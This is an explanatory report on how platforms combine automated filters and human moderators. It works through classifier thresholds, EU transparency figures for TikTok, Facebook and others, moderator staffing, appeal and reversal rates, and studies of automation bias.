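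A post that the filter scores low and leaves up reaches a human reviewer mainly when a user reports it. The blogging platform Tumblr promises in its *Digital Services Act* (2026) that a person will review every report. TikTok's staff review complex and disputed cases, including posts flagged after user reports, according to 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*. In the second half of 2025, TikTok received 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech in the EU, covering 30,128 separate items, according to Social Media Today.

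Very little enforcement begins with a formal notice of illegal content, however. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiled the figures that eight platforms submitted for that half-year. Facebook reported 155,213 actions after such notices from the public and 171.8 million that it took on its own initiative to enforce its own rules, which is fewer than one for every thousand. The number of notices also depends on how easy they are to send. In December 2026, Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) covered the demands on Facebook and Instagram to simplify their notice process.

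### The human choices inside a filter

People decide what the filter looks for before it scores anything. They start with the text of the rules, most of which are the companies' own. According to the European Commission, 99 per cent of moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 enforced a platform's terms and conditions. Small changes in wording can change what the software looks for. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would remove content about QAnon and Antifa when a post also contained "content-level threat signals", and somebody then has to decide what counts as such a signal.

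People also label the posts a classifier learns from and the samples later used to measure its success. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of how often people on Instagram saw adult nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta attributes the rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflows that altered how they labelled the samples, in which case the posts themselves may not have changed.

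The platform also chooses the order in which moderators review queued posts. A post with a score of 0.7 and two million expected views may deserve attention before one with a score of 0.9 and forty expected views, although the second is more likely to break a rule. A platform can also put threats of suicide ahead of both. If the queue grows faster than moderators can clear it, they may never reach the low-priority posts.

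Different posts can go to different reviewers. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes Dynamic-Multi Review, a system meant to keep highly sensitive posts about activism and journalism with the company's most specialised reviewers. This helps a war photographer only if a person or software first recognises the picture as sensitive.

### Ten million posts and two thresholds

Suppose users upload 10 million posts and 50,000 of them (0.5 per cent) break a rule. That proportion is realistic, at least for video. TikTok removed about 188.3 million of the 42.2 billion videos users published worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, or just over 0.4 per cent, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*.

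The classifier catches 90 per cent of the 50,000 and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other 9.95 million. It therefore flags 45,000 posts correctly and 49,750 wrongly, so fewer than half of its flags are right. This happens because the posts it is meant to catch are rare, as fighters were in the earlier example of a city with many civilians.

If the software removed every post it flagged, it would wrongly delete 49,750 posts. If it sent all those posts to reviewers, at one minute each, the work would take about 197 eight-hour shifts. A second, higher threshold divides the flagged posts between the software and the reviewers. The table shows invented results for three positions of this upper threshold, with the lower one fixed.

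| Upper threshold | Removed automatically | Wrongly removed | Sent to reviewers | Rule-breaking posts in the queue | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 50,000 | 10,000 | 44,750 | 5,000 | 93 |
| Middle | 31,500 | 1,500 | 63,250 | 15,000 | 132 |
| Highest | 20,300 | 300 | 74,450 | 25,000 | 155 |

Moving the upper threshold from its lowest to its highest position prevents 9,700 wrongful automatic removals and requires 62 more shifts. It also leaves 20,000 more rule-breaking posts waiting for a reviewer, and people can see them in the meantime unless the platform hides queued posts. A platform might accept this for insults but not for videos of a shooting, so it has no reason to use the same threshold for both.

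The threshold also changes the reviewers' job. When it is lowest, the software handles most of the clear violations, and only about 11 per cent of the posts in the reviewers' queue break a rule. When it is highest, about a third do. A reviewer who finds nearly nine in ten posts harmless may start to expect the next one to be harmless too.

Lowering the threshold for entering the queue catches more violations but also adds many more harmless posts. Suppose the classifier then catches 95 per cent of violations but wrongly flags 1.5 per cent of everything else. This adds 2,500 rule-breaking posts and 99,500 harmless ones to the queue. With the upper threshold in the middle position, the queue grows from 63,250 to 165,250. The same staff would need more than two and a half times as long to get through it, which delays decisions on the posts already there.

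### The first harmonised EU reports

Companies had to publish their first reports in a common EU format, covering July to December 2025, by the end of February 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the template makes it easy to compare how many moderation decisions platforms make. Trujillo and colleagues tabulated the values in the companies' files. The actions below are those platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their own rules.

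| Platform | Actions (millions) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Facebook | 171.8 | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 55.9 | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 30.0 | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| X | 20.9 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 | 84% | 94% | 95% |

Precision is the share of the software's flags that were right, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that it caught. Accuracy is the share of all its decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post alone. The classifier in the worked example has a precision of 47 per cent, a recall of 90 per cent and an accuracy of 99.45 per cent. Because almost all posts are harmless, software that never flagged anything would have a slightly higher accuracy of 99.5 per cent, so Facebook's perfect accuracy is no great achievement.

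TikTok and Facebook also seem to calculate the same measures on different sets of posts. TikTok's precision and recall imply that for every 100 rule-breaking posts, its software missed 6.2 and wrongly flagged 2.3 harmless ones, a total of 8.5 mistakes. Its accuracy implies 8.2 mistakes for every 100 posts tested. Both can be true only if about 96 of every 100 tested posts broke the rules. The proportion among all TikTok uploads is far lower, so the company probably tested its software mostly on posts that it had already found to be violations. Facebook's three figures are consistent with a calculation over all posts, few of which break the rules.

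If this is right, TikTok's recall of 94 per cent and Facebook's 52 per cent are not comparable, because a test on known violations can't count the violations that nobody found. Facebook's figure may be lower partly because the company looked harder for violations it had missed. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of posts, although averaging across countries might explain this. YouTube's recall for user content would mean that its software missed nearly every violation, while its file for advertisements gives 99.96 per cent. The first figure is hard to reconcile with the high level of automation YouTube also reports, so it probably has an unusual definition or contains an error.

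The widely reported TikTok figures are mostly sound. Social Media Today and Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* both cite the company's report that it removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU, and that its systems acted on 93.8 per cent of violating content without human review. But TikTok's data file lists 93.8 per cent as recall, the share of violations that software caught. This fits the calculation above. If the company counts only violations it found, that share could be the same as the share software handled alone.

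The percentage implies that about 105 million of the 112 million removals were automatic and 7 million involved a person. TikTok says 97.6 per cent of the automated decisions were confirmed as correct. That would leave about 2.5 million wrong ones in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day.

The total is also an unreliable measure of change over time. TikTok (2025) reported only 27.8 million removals for the first half of that year, but Global Dating Insights notes that the later count included comments for the first time. The 258.7 million actions in TikTok's file presumably include measures milder than removal, such as limits on recommendation.

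It is hard to give a comparable share of automated decisions for the other platforms. Facebook and Instagram report extensive automation, but neither classed any decision as fully automated in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. YouTube's report gives a much higher automated share than its database entries do. X marked nearly all its entries as not automated, even though they show that it acted almost instantly.

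Some of these figures may still change. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the first version after about a month. The European Commission discussed the reports and the database with platforms and national regulators on 2 December, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

### What a high automated share consists of

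An automated share of 94 per cent may mostly reflect the removal of spam, rather than decisions about contested posts. Suppose a platform's software removes 9.4 million copies of an advertisement for fake watches, and human reviewers decide 600,000 difficult cases about politics and religion. The automated share is 94 per cent, even though software decided none of the difficult cases. If the spammers double their output, the share rises to 97 per cent without any change in how the platform treats political speech.

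The published categories partly support this reading. Social Media Today lists regulated goods and sensitive and mature themes as the main reasons for TikTok's removals. Meta removed about 5.46 million advertisements from Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026, according to Medienmanager's *Was Plattformen gegen Desinformation unternehmen* (2026), an article on the platforms' disinformation reports in Europe. Meta attributed only 67,225 of these removals, or 1.2 per cent, to its rules on misinformation or inauthentic behaviour. Known abuse material also adds to the automatic total, since one decision about a file can lead to the removal of thousands of copies.

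But even if only one in a hundred of TikTok's roughly 105 million automatic removals concerned contested speech, software alone decided more than a million such cases in six months. The error rate for those cases could also be much higher than the average. An overall precision of 97.6 per cent is consistent with a filter that is right 99 per cent of the time about spam and 71 per cent of the time about hate speech, if 5 per cent of its decisions concern hate speech and the rest spam. Precision figures for each category would show whether the error rate is higher for contested speech.

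### Context, satire and smaller languages

Filters do worst when the meaning of a post depends on something outside it. A woman who quotes an insult that a stranger shouted at her uses the same words as the stranger. A satirist may repeat a slogan to mock it, and a classifier that scores only the text has almost nothing to distinguish mockery from support. Fingerprints have a similar weakness, because a news report about an attack can contain the same footage as the attacker's own upload.

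A reviewer could often resolve these cases by reading the conversation or looking at who posted it. But the filter sends reviewers the posts with uncertain scores, and a post whose meaning is unclear without context can still get a confident score. If the insult scores 0.97 and the upper threshold is 0.95, the software removes the woman's post before any person has considered the context.

Outside reviewers find many errors, both in what platforms remove and in what they leave up. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin that hears moderation disputes, reviewed cases where platforms had left up reported hate speech, and judged that they should have removed it in 70 per cent of them. It disagreed with 52 per cent of the removals it reviewed, as the German news site netzpolitik.org reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*. These percentages are far higher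 than for moderation as a whole because users had chosen to dispute the decisions. The platforms' human moderators, rather than their software, probably made some of the mistakes.

Classifiers have fewer examples to learn from in smaller languages. The EU requires very large platforms to report accuracy for each of its 24 official languages, which would show where classifiers are weak, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content. Country figures are a poor substitute because they can mix languages, as Estonia's average would with posts in Estonian, Russian and English.

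An overall average almost completely hides a filter's poor performance in a language with few violations. If a filter catches 95 per cent of violations in the main languages and 50 per cent in a language with 1 per cent of all violations, its overall recall is still 94.6 per cent. Speakers of that language would still be exposed to half of the violations in it.

### Meta's change of January 2025

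Until January 2025, Meta's software searched for almost every kind of rule-breaking. That month the company announced that automatic scanning would focus on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for somebody to report the post. It also said it would require more confidence before removing posts automatically, which amounts to raising the upper threshold.

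Under the new policy, a human reviewer may see an ordinary insult only after its target has seen it and complained. Meta removes fewer harmless posts by mistake, but users have to find more of the harmful ones themselves, and reviewers may never see an insult in a closed group where everybody enjoys it. Meta also replaced its US fact-checking programme with Community Notes, which users write. According to Medienmanager, Meta had not yet introduced Community Notes in the European Economic Area in the first half of 2026. It still works with outside fact-checkers in the EU.

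Meta says the change has reduced mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision worldwide at more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was still wrong. Nightingale, writing for the conservative outlet The Post Millennial, gives Meta's counts of false positives that quarter as upwards of 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or more than 570,000 a day in total. Meta prefers to compare the errors with everything users posted, of which it wrongly removed fewer than one item in a thousand.

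Wrongful removals can fall simply because a company removes less, so the more useful test is how much rule-breaking content people now see. Meta reported in the third quarter of 2025 that this had stayed about the same in most categories, but that nudity and violent content had risen on both platforms, and bullying and harassment had risen on Facebook. Meta attributed most of the increase to its new reviewer training. This may be true, but it also means that the measurement changed in the same year as the policy, so the policy's effect is hard to isolate.

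The January change might also help explain why Facebook's software caught only 52 per cent of violations in the EU, since it no longer searches for all of them. There is no figure in the same format from before the change to compare it with.

A filter can fail suddenly even when its average precision has improved. In the last quarter of 2025, a software bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company calls a very brief period. A bug in a filter can affect everyone's posts at once, whereas a reviewer who misreads a rule makes mistakes in only one queue.

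### Language models as moderators

A conventional classifier learns a rule from thousands of labelled posts. A language model can take the rule itself as input, along with the post and perhaps the conversation around it, and return a decision with written reasons. If the company changes the rule, staff can edit the instructions instead of labelling new examples for retraining, though they still need labelled posts to check whether the model applies the new rule correctly.

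A language model could help with satire and quotation because it can use context that a simpler classifier never receives, but it costs more to run on each post. A platform may therefore use a cheap classifier to flag suspicious posts and a language model to recheck them. The language model then never receives the posts that the classifier missed. Its written reasons may be useful to a reviewer, but they do not necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer.

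Meta reported in December 2025 that the latest language models had outperformed both its existing automation and its human reviewers in one test, which involved detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. The company published no error rates. The result is also weak evidence of how well the models would detect hate speech, because a suspected impersonator can usually be compared with the celebrity's real account, which makes the decision easier to check than a judgement about a joke on religion.

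Even so, Meta had begun to deploy these models by March 2026 and plans to move to them over the next few years. It plans to have people review less of the work that software can easily do and give more attention to the most sensitive cases. TikTok was also testing language models in 2025, according to its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*.

The number of removals that involve a person is falling at TikTok. In the first quarter of 2026 the company removed 184.0 million videos worldwide, 178.0 million of them by automation, which leaves about 6 million, according to IT-Online's *TikTok removed over 1-million SA videos in Q1* (2026). In the second quarter total removals rose, but the number not automated fell to about 5 million, and the automated share reached a record 97.4 per cent. TikTok credits "trend models and AI moderation" but doesn't say how much language models contributed. Its reviewers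 also examine posts that they leave up, so these figures don't measure their whole workload.

Meta uses AI to find rule-breaking content and has started to use it to estimate how much of that content people see. If the same kind of model does both jobs, a joke that the filter mistakes for a threat may also count as a correct removal in the statistics. Strike assessments have the same weakness when they rely on the data used to select the target. Having people label a random sample of posts without seeing the model's label would help reveal such errors, including rule-breaking posts that no filter flagged and no user reported.

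## What human moderators review, and what happens on appeal

When a filter sends a post for human review, it goes to a moderator who may work for the platform or for a contractor such as Accenture. The moderator's job is in one respect easier than checking a target list, because the moderator can see the post itself, while an analyst has to infer from data whether a man is a combatant. But the post alone may not be enough to judge by, and how much more the moderator can find out depends on the software and the workload.

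### What the screen shows

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes some of the tools its reviewers had in the first half of 2025. Software could highlight slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, depending on the region. Pop-up notes explained what certain words meant and how they should affect the decision.

Highlighting helps a reviewer who doesn't know a particular slur. It also draws attention to the word and away from how the user was using it, which is a problem for the woman in the earlier example who quotes a stranger's insult. Meta doesn't say in its report whether reviewers also see the classifier's score or a suggested label. If they do, they know the classifier's answer before forming their own. A company could hide the score until the reviewer has decided.

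Platforms commonly turn a rule into a decision tree, a fixed series of questions in which each answer determines the next. For hate speech, a tree might first ask whether the post refers to a protected group, then whether it attacks that group, and then whether the user is quoting the attack to condemn it. Reviewers in different countries are more likely to agree if they follow the same tree, and users can reasonably expect that consistency. But much of the discretion then moves from the reviewer to whoever wrote the questions. If no question covers satire, a reviewer who can see that a post is a joke must either remove it or answer an earlier question falsely.

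Some wrong removals break the platform's own rules. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* describes a Czech photographer who blurred both nipples in an artistic nude, as Meta's rules required, but still had it removed from Facebook. The Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

### Quotas, audits and distress

Meta's report gives no daily quota or time per post. With a hypothetical quota of 500 posts in seven working hours, a moderator would have about 50 seconds for each. That is ample time to judge a photograph of a pistol with a price on it, but not a three-minute video or a reported comment that is the fortieth reply in a quarrel.

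Moderators can save time on easy posts and spend it on hard ones, as long as the queue contains enough easy posts. Filters remove many of the easiest violations before anyone sees them. If filters remove more of these and the quota stays the same, moderators have less time for each hard post, even though the average time per post hasn't changed.

Companies also check their moderators' work. Meta regularly audits random samples of decisions made by software and by people, and measures them against its "expectations for policy enforcement". Such audits catch carelessness, but they measure agreement with the auditor. If a moderator reads the whole thread, realises that a comment is sarcastic and leaves it up, an auditor who applies the decision tree to the comment alone will record an error. Moderators whose pay or contract depends on the score would do better to predict the auditor's answer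 than to work out their own. They would have a reason to look more closely if auditors saw the same context and could record that the rule itself was at fault.

Much of this work is outsourced, and some of it is distressing. Former moderators employed by outside firms in Kenya have sued Meta. They described post-traumatic stress disorder and other serious mental health problems after earning $1.50 an hour to watch extremely violent and explicit material, according to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, which relays a Guardian article of November 2026. Meta's 2025 report states that its contracts require vendors to provide high-quality support on pay, working conditions and psychological care, including a support programme available at all hours. The two accounts don't strictly conflict, because Meta was describing its contracts rather than the moderators' past experience.

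Neither account measures how distress affects moderators' decisions. A moderator who dreads the next video might plausibly stop watching after seeing enough to justify removing it, and so miss the newsreader who appears at the end. Testing this would require comparing the error rates of moderators who see different amounts of violent material.

Outsourcing can also separate the person who notices a bad rule from the people who can change it. A contractor in Nairobi may see the same harmless phrase removed every day, but the staff who write the policy work for another company. The analyst who recognised the school in Minab had a similar problem.

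### How many moderators, and in which languages

TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. That was 64 more than in the previous half-year, but 41 per cent fewer than the 6,354 it reported for the first half of 2024. It had 189 million monthly users in the EU in 2026, or about 50,000 per moderator.

TikTok removed around 104 million items in the EU in that half-year, about 6.1 million of them with a person involved. With 3,738 moderators and 125 working days, that is about 13 removals per moderator per day. The pace of the work is hard to judge from these figures, which leave out the posts moderators examined and kept.

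The totals also don't show how few moderators some languages have. Euronews (2024) reported that in the first half of 2024, TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and eight who covered both Croatian and Serbian. It had none dedicated to Maltese or Irish.

Meta's figures for Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025 are just as uneven. The company counted 3,045 reviewers for Spanish and 2,154 for Portuguese, in teams that also provide global coverage. It had 635 for German, three each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. If a user appeals a decision made by the only Maltese reviewer, the appeal has to go to the same reviewer, to someone who can't read the post, or to software.

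For each language, Meta also publishes the share of automatically removed Facebook posts that it later restored. Maltese had the highest rate of the 24 official EU languages, at 24.7 per cent. Irish had one of the lowest, at 6.3 per cent, while the rate for Spanish was 20.6 per cent. The software is unlikely to understand Irish much better than Spanish, so the low Irish rate probably means that few people appealed over posts in Irish, or that nobody who handled the appeals could recognise a mistake.

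About 4,600 reviewers worldwide handled categories such as nudity, for which Meta considers the user's language irrelevant. This works for most pornography, but a caption can explain that a picture shows how to check for breast cancer, and a reviewer who can't read the caption has to guess.

### The cuts at TikTok and Meta

TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to cut several hundred moderation jobs in Britain, where it employed about 2,500 people, and to cut others in Asia. According to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site citing PCMag, the company wanted to concentrate its operations in fewer places and said automation would reduce moderators' workload and their exposure to graphic content. The announcement came as staff in London prepared to vote on forming a union.

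In July 2026 TikTok proposed to cut about 300 jobs in Ireland. Moise (2026), in *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*, reports that the company wanted to strengthen the global model for its safety teams and use new technology to make moderation more efficient. TikTok also promised hundreds of new specialist posts in Dublin. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) adds that there had been several rounds of cuts in Singapore. The Irish consultation began after the first half of 2026, so the count of 3,738 moderators doesn't reflect it.

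Sparing people the sight of violent videos is a good reason to automate, given what the Kenyan moderators describe. But former TikTok moderators told reporters that the software often mistakes a hand shaped like a gun for a firearm, and stains on a wall for blood. A person could correct either mistake in a second or two, but only by looking at the post.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors as it introduced more advanced AI. It promised to deploy these systems only where they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It also claimed that they could work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that had supplied moderators.

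By 2026, language models had taken over roughly half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta planned to raise the share above 90 per cent for some kinds of content by the end of the year. The newspaper expected the company to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta disputed that cost was the reason and said the models were better. In November, employees told The Guardian that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their members. One described trying to raise a problem with a team and learning that the team no longer existed.

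As evidence of better quality, Meta reports that its models made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and caught 10 per cent more violations. If people get ten decisions in a hundred wrong, the models would get 8.7 wrong, which would be a real improvement. But as Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out, these were internal tests, and accounts of them don't explain what counted as a mistake or which languages they covered.

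The employees complained mainly that the software misunderstands context, especially outside English. Both they and Meta could be right, because Meta's average could include poor results in smaller languages. The Decoder also reports that Meta trained the models on past decisions by human reviewers, so the models may have learned any habits those reviewers had formed under the quotas and audits.

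### The first appeal

When a user appeals against a removal, the platform can send the post straight to a second reviewer. Alternatively, it can run the post through another model first, restore it if the new score is low enough, and send it to a person only if it isn't. EU law doesn't allow platforms to decide such appeals by software alone, but the outcome looks much the same to the user whichever route the appeal takes.

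Facebook received about 2.3 million complaints in the EU about removed posts in the first half of 2025. Another 1.9 million came from people who had reported a post and objected when it stayed up, and 3.8 million concerned closed accounts. Across Facebook and Instagram, the median time to a decision was 0.9 hours.

Formal notices of illegal content took much longer than appeals, with a median of 9.2 hours to act. Meta states that people process all of these notices except duplicates, which receive the decision already made on the original. The difference suggests that software handles many appeals, but it may also arise because notices can require a legal assessment or because Meta handles appeals first.

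The volume of complaints doesn't settle the matter either. The three groups of Facebook complaints add up to about 44,000 a day. Reviewing them would fill 92 eight-hour shifts a day at one minute each, which a company with thousands of reviewers could staff, or more than 900 at ten minutes each.

Meta has been more specific about appeals over closed accounts. According to Infobae, it said in a policy document updated on 19 March 2026 that people would continue to make the final decision on these appeals. Briefly's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* quotes a looser version, that people "play a key role". That wording could also describe people who design the system and check a sample of cases, without deciding each one.

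Users report that they can't reach anyone. Meta employees told The Guardian that it had become much harder to find a person who could reverse a removal, even for people who know somebody at the company. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Infobae attributes 514 of them to Meta's platforms, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) attributes all 657. Of the 296 cases in which the user is known to have appealed, the group could document a reply in only 98, and it couldn't tell whether a person had written those replies. People brought these cases to a campaign group, so the figures can't show how often appeals in general go unanswered.

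KPMG, an accounting firm that compared audits of platforms under the Digital Services Act, found that auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation than on any other area, with complaint handling among the worst. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions doesn't comply with the Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. When a post depends on context, an appeal form that doesn't let users explain what they meant gives the second reviewer no more information than the first had.

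### What a reversal rate can show

Platforms reversed almost 50 million, or 30 per cent, of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed through internal systems in the two years to February 2026. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents this as a success for users, but doesn't report how many of those appeals a person decided.

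The 30 per cent isn't an error rate for moderation, because people don't appeal at random. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 50,000 of those removals are wrong, an error rate of 5 per cent. If 30 per cent of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 3 per cent of the others do, the platform receives 15,000 justified appeals and 28,500 unjustified ones. Reviewers who never made a mistake would reverse 34 per cent of the removals appealed.

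Now suppose the platform hides the appeal button, so that only 10 per cent of the wronged users find it, while users who were not wronged appeal as often as before. The reversal rate drops to 15 per cent, although the filter is no better and 10,000 more mistakes go uncorrected. A falling reversal rate can therefore mean that decisions have improved, that appeals have become harder to make, or that second reviewers have become more inclined to agree with the first decision.

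Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 show how much the rate varies from rule to rule. Meta warns that some posts were restored after complaints from an earlier period, so the last column is approximate.

| Rule | Removals made by software | Complaints | Posts restored | Restored per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 41,393 | 38,730 | 94 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55 |
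| Spam | 99% | 389,031 | 105,829 | 27 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 312,166 | 54,020 | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 120,055 | 19,443 | 16 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12 |
| All rules | 81% | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35 |

People made most of the removals for bullying and violence, and Facebook restored fewer than one in five of the appealed posts. Software made nearly all the removals for nudity, and Facebook restored more than half of the posts appealed. People may make better first decisions, but reviewers may also be reluctant to overrule each other, or it may be easier to show that a picture isn't pornographic than that a remark isn't bullying. Spam doesn't fit the pattern, perhaps because many of the people who appeal are spammers. Users appealed 23 per cent of removals for bullying but under 4 per cent of those for spam, so the appealed posts are a different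 kind of sample for each rule.

Meta doesn't explain the 94 per cent restoration rate for cybersecurity, but it looks more like the correction of a faulty filter than the result of tens of thousands of separate human judgements. If a platform finds that its software has been blocking a harmless website and restores every affected post at once, each post may count as a successful appeal, even though a single engineer might have made the decision without reading any of them.

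Meta uses reversals only as a rough guide to accuracy, because "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". Reversal rates are most useful for identifying which kinds of decisions need closer review. When Facebook restores more than half of the nudity removals that users challenge, somebody should examine a random sample of the unchallenged ones.

### Outside dispute bodies

Users in the EU who lose the first appeal can take the dispute to a certified outside body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, is free for users. It received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which about 12,400 fell within its remit. It asks the platform for the post, and its staff then decide whether the platform followed its own rules. Decisions took 65 days on average.

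The staff disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the 2,907 cases where they could examine the content. They made another 7,378 decisions by default. If the platform doesn't supply the post within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user without seeing it. Counting the defaults as reversals would raise the overall reversal rate to 88 per cent, but defaults make up nearly three-quarters of the decisions, and they show only that the platform didn't supply the post, not whether its original decision was right.

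Defaults were much more common when the platform had removed the post. Around two-thirds of the Centre's nearly 1,800 decisions about removed content were defaults, compared with about a third of its decisions about posts that the platform had left up. This is probably because the Centre can open the user's link if a post is still online, but only the platform has a copy of a post it has removed.

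The 70 per cent reversal rate mentioned earlier is based on 1,433 posts that platforms had left up after they were reported as hate speech. The Centre disagreed with the platform on 1,006 of them. The rate ranged from 58 per cent for YouTube to 83 per cent for TikTok.

Campaign groups supplied many of these cases. Three organisations that work on hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 posts that platforms had left up and the Centre reviewed under all rules. The Centre sided with them 68 per cent of the time, and the rate for everybody else works out at about 58 per cent. Experienced groups pick clearer violations, but that doesn't explain the whole result.

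digiQ, a Slovak group, had the highest success rate, at 84 per cent. According to Appeals Centre Europe, most of digiQ's cases were posts in Slovak that the filters had missed or the platforms had never assessed. A reversal in such a case may not contradict any human moderator, because the appeal may be the first time anyone with authority over the dispute has read the post.

People who report posts are much less likely to succeed through Facebook's own process. Only about one in ten complaints about posts left up led to a removal in the first half of 2025, while the Centre disagreed with Facebook on 55 per cent of the left-up posts it examined. The cases aren't the same, and people who go to an outside body have presumably thought harder about the rules, but the gap is large enough that Facebook's second review probably misses many violations.

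The Centre has been able to review very few account suspensions. More than 14,000 people asked it to review one, and over 5,000 of those requests were within its remit. By the end of March 2026 it had examined the content in fewer than 150 of them. It overturned 35 per cent of those suspensions, a lower rate than for posts, but the sample is small and the platforms chose what to send.

Some platforms told the Centre that they couldn't find the post that had led to the suspension, and others sent only the user's profile text. This is poor cooperation, but the platforms may also have had a real difficulty. Most of the accounts had been banned under rules about accounts themselves, and a platform that judges an account fake from its pattern of activity may have no single offending post. It should still be able to supply the evidence it used. Without that evidence, nobody outside the company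 can tell whether a person would accept the grounds for the suspension.

Outside rulings aren't binding, so a user who wins may still get nothing. Facebook reviews each ruling and then makes its own decision, which took a median of 42.5 hours in the first half of 2025. It reported putting 32 per cent of the rulings into effect in that period. After a Champions League match in March 2026, a campaign group reported hundreds of racist comments on Instagram, many comparing Black footballers to monkeys. The Centre reviewed 20 of them and found that Meta should have removed them all. Several were still online when it published its report.

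### The Oversight Board and the courts

Some users can also appeal to the Oversight Board, an independent body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Board members study a case in far more detail than a moderator can. Meta has committed to following the Board's rulings on individual posts, but treats its broader recommendations as advice. The Board chooses its cases and can hear only a tiny fraction of the millions of complaints Facebook receives.

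The Oversight Board's influence therefore depends mostly on its recommendations. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025. A response can be a refusal, so this figure doesn't show how many Meta adopted.

Users can also sue. A judge can hear both sides and demand documents that an outside dispute body can only request, and the platform has to obey the ruling. But a court case costs more and takes longer than most people would accept over one post. It makes more sense for someone whose income depends on their account.

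In the second half of 2025, the Oversight Board agreed to examine for the first time how Meta disables accounts. On 4 June 2026 it recommended clearer explanations for users and more effective appeals, with human review in difficult cases. Less than three months earlier, Meta had said that people would continue to make the final decision on those appeals.

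## How well people check a machine's recommendations

Human review of an appeal, or of a target proposed by software, is useful only if the reviewer notices when the software is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's conclusions too much, makes this less likely. Mary Cummings, an American academic, summarised this tendency in 2006, according to The Conversation.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when an analyst confirms the software's rating of a baker as a fighter. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. Staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike may have made this mistake. A moderator could make it by approving an abusive comment because the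 software highlighted no slur.

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A good reviewer therefore has to catch the machine's errors and still accept its correct results.

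### Identifying aircraft at West Point

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had either seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. After they answered, they usually received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university.

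In the five easier rounds, participants could see enough to work out the right answer themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, civilians switched to the wrong answer an estimated 18.2 per cent of the time and cadets 8.3 per cent. This is encouraging, and one of very few such results from people training to be officers.

The cadet figure rests on only 20 errors, however, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. The civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right compared with 52 per cent for civilians, although the estimates adjust for this. The measure also leaves out people whose first answer was wrong and who received AI advice that confirmed it.

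The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure seems to include trials in which people kept an answer that was already right, so it is a poor measure of distrust.

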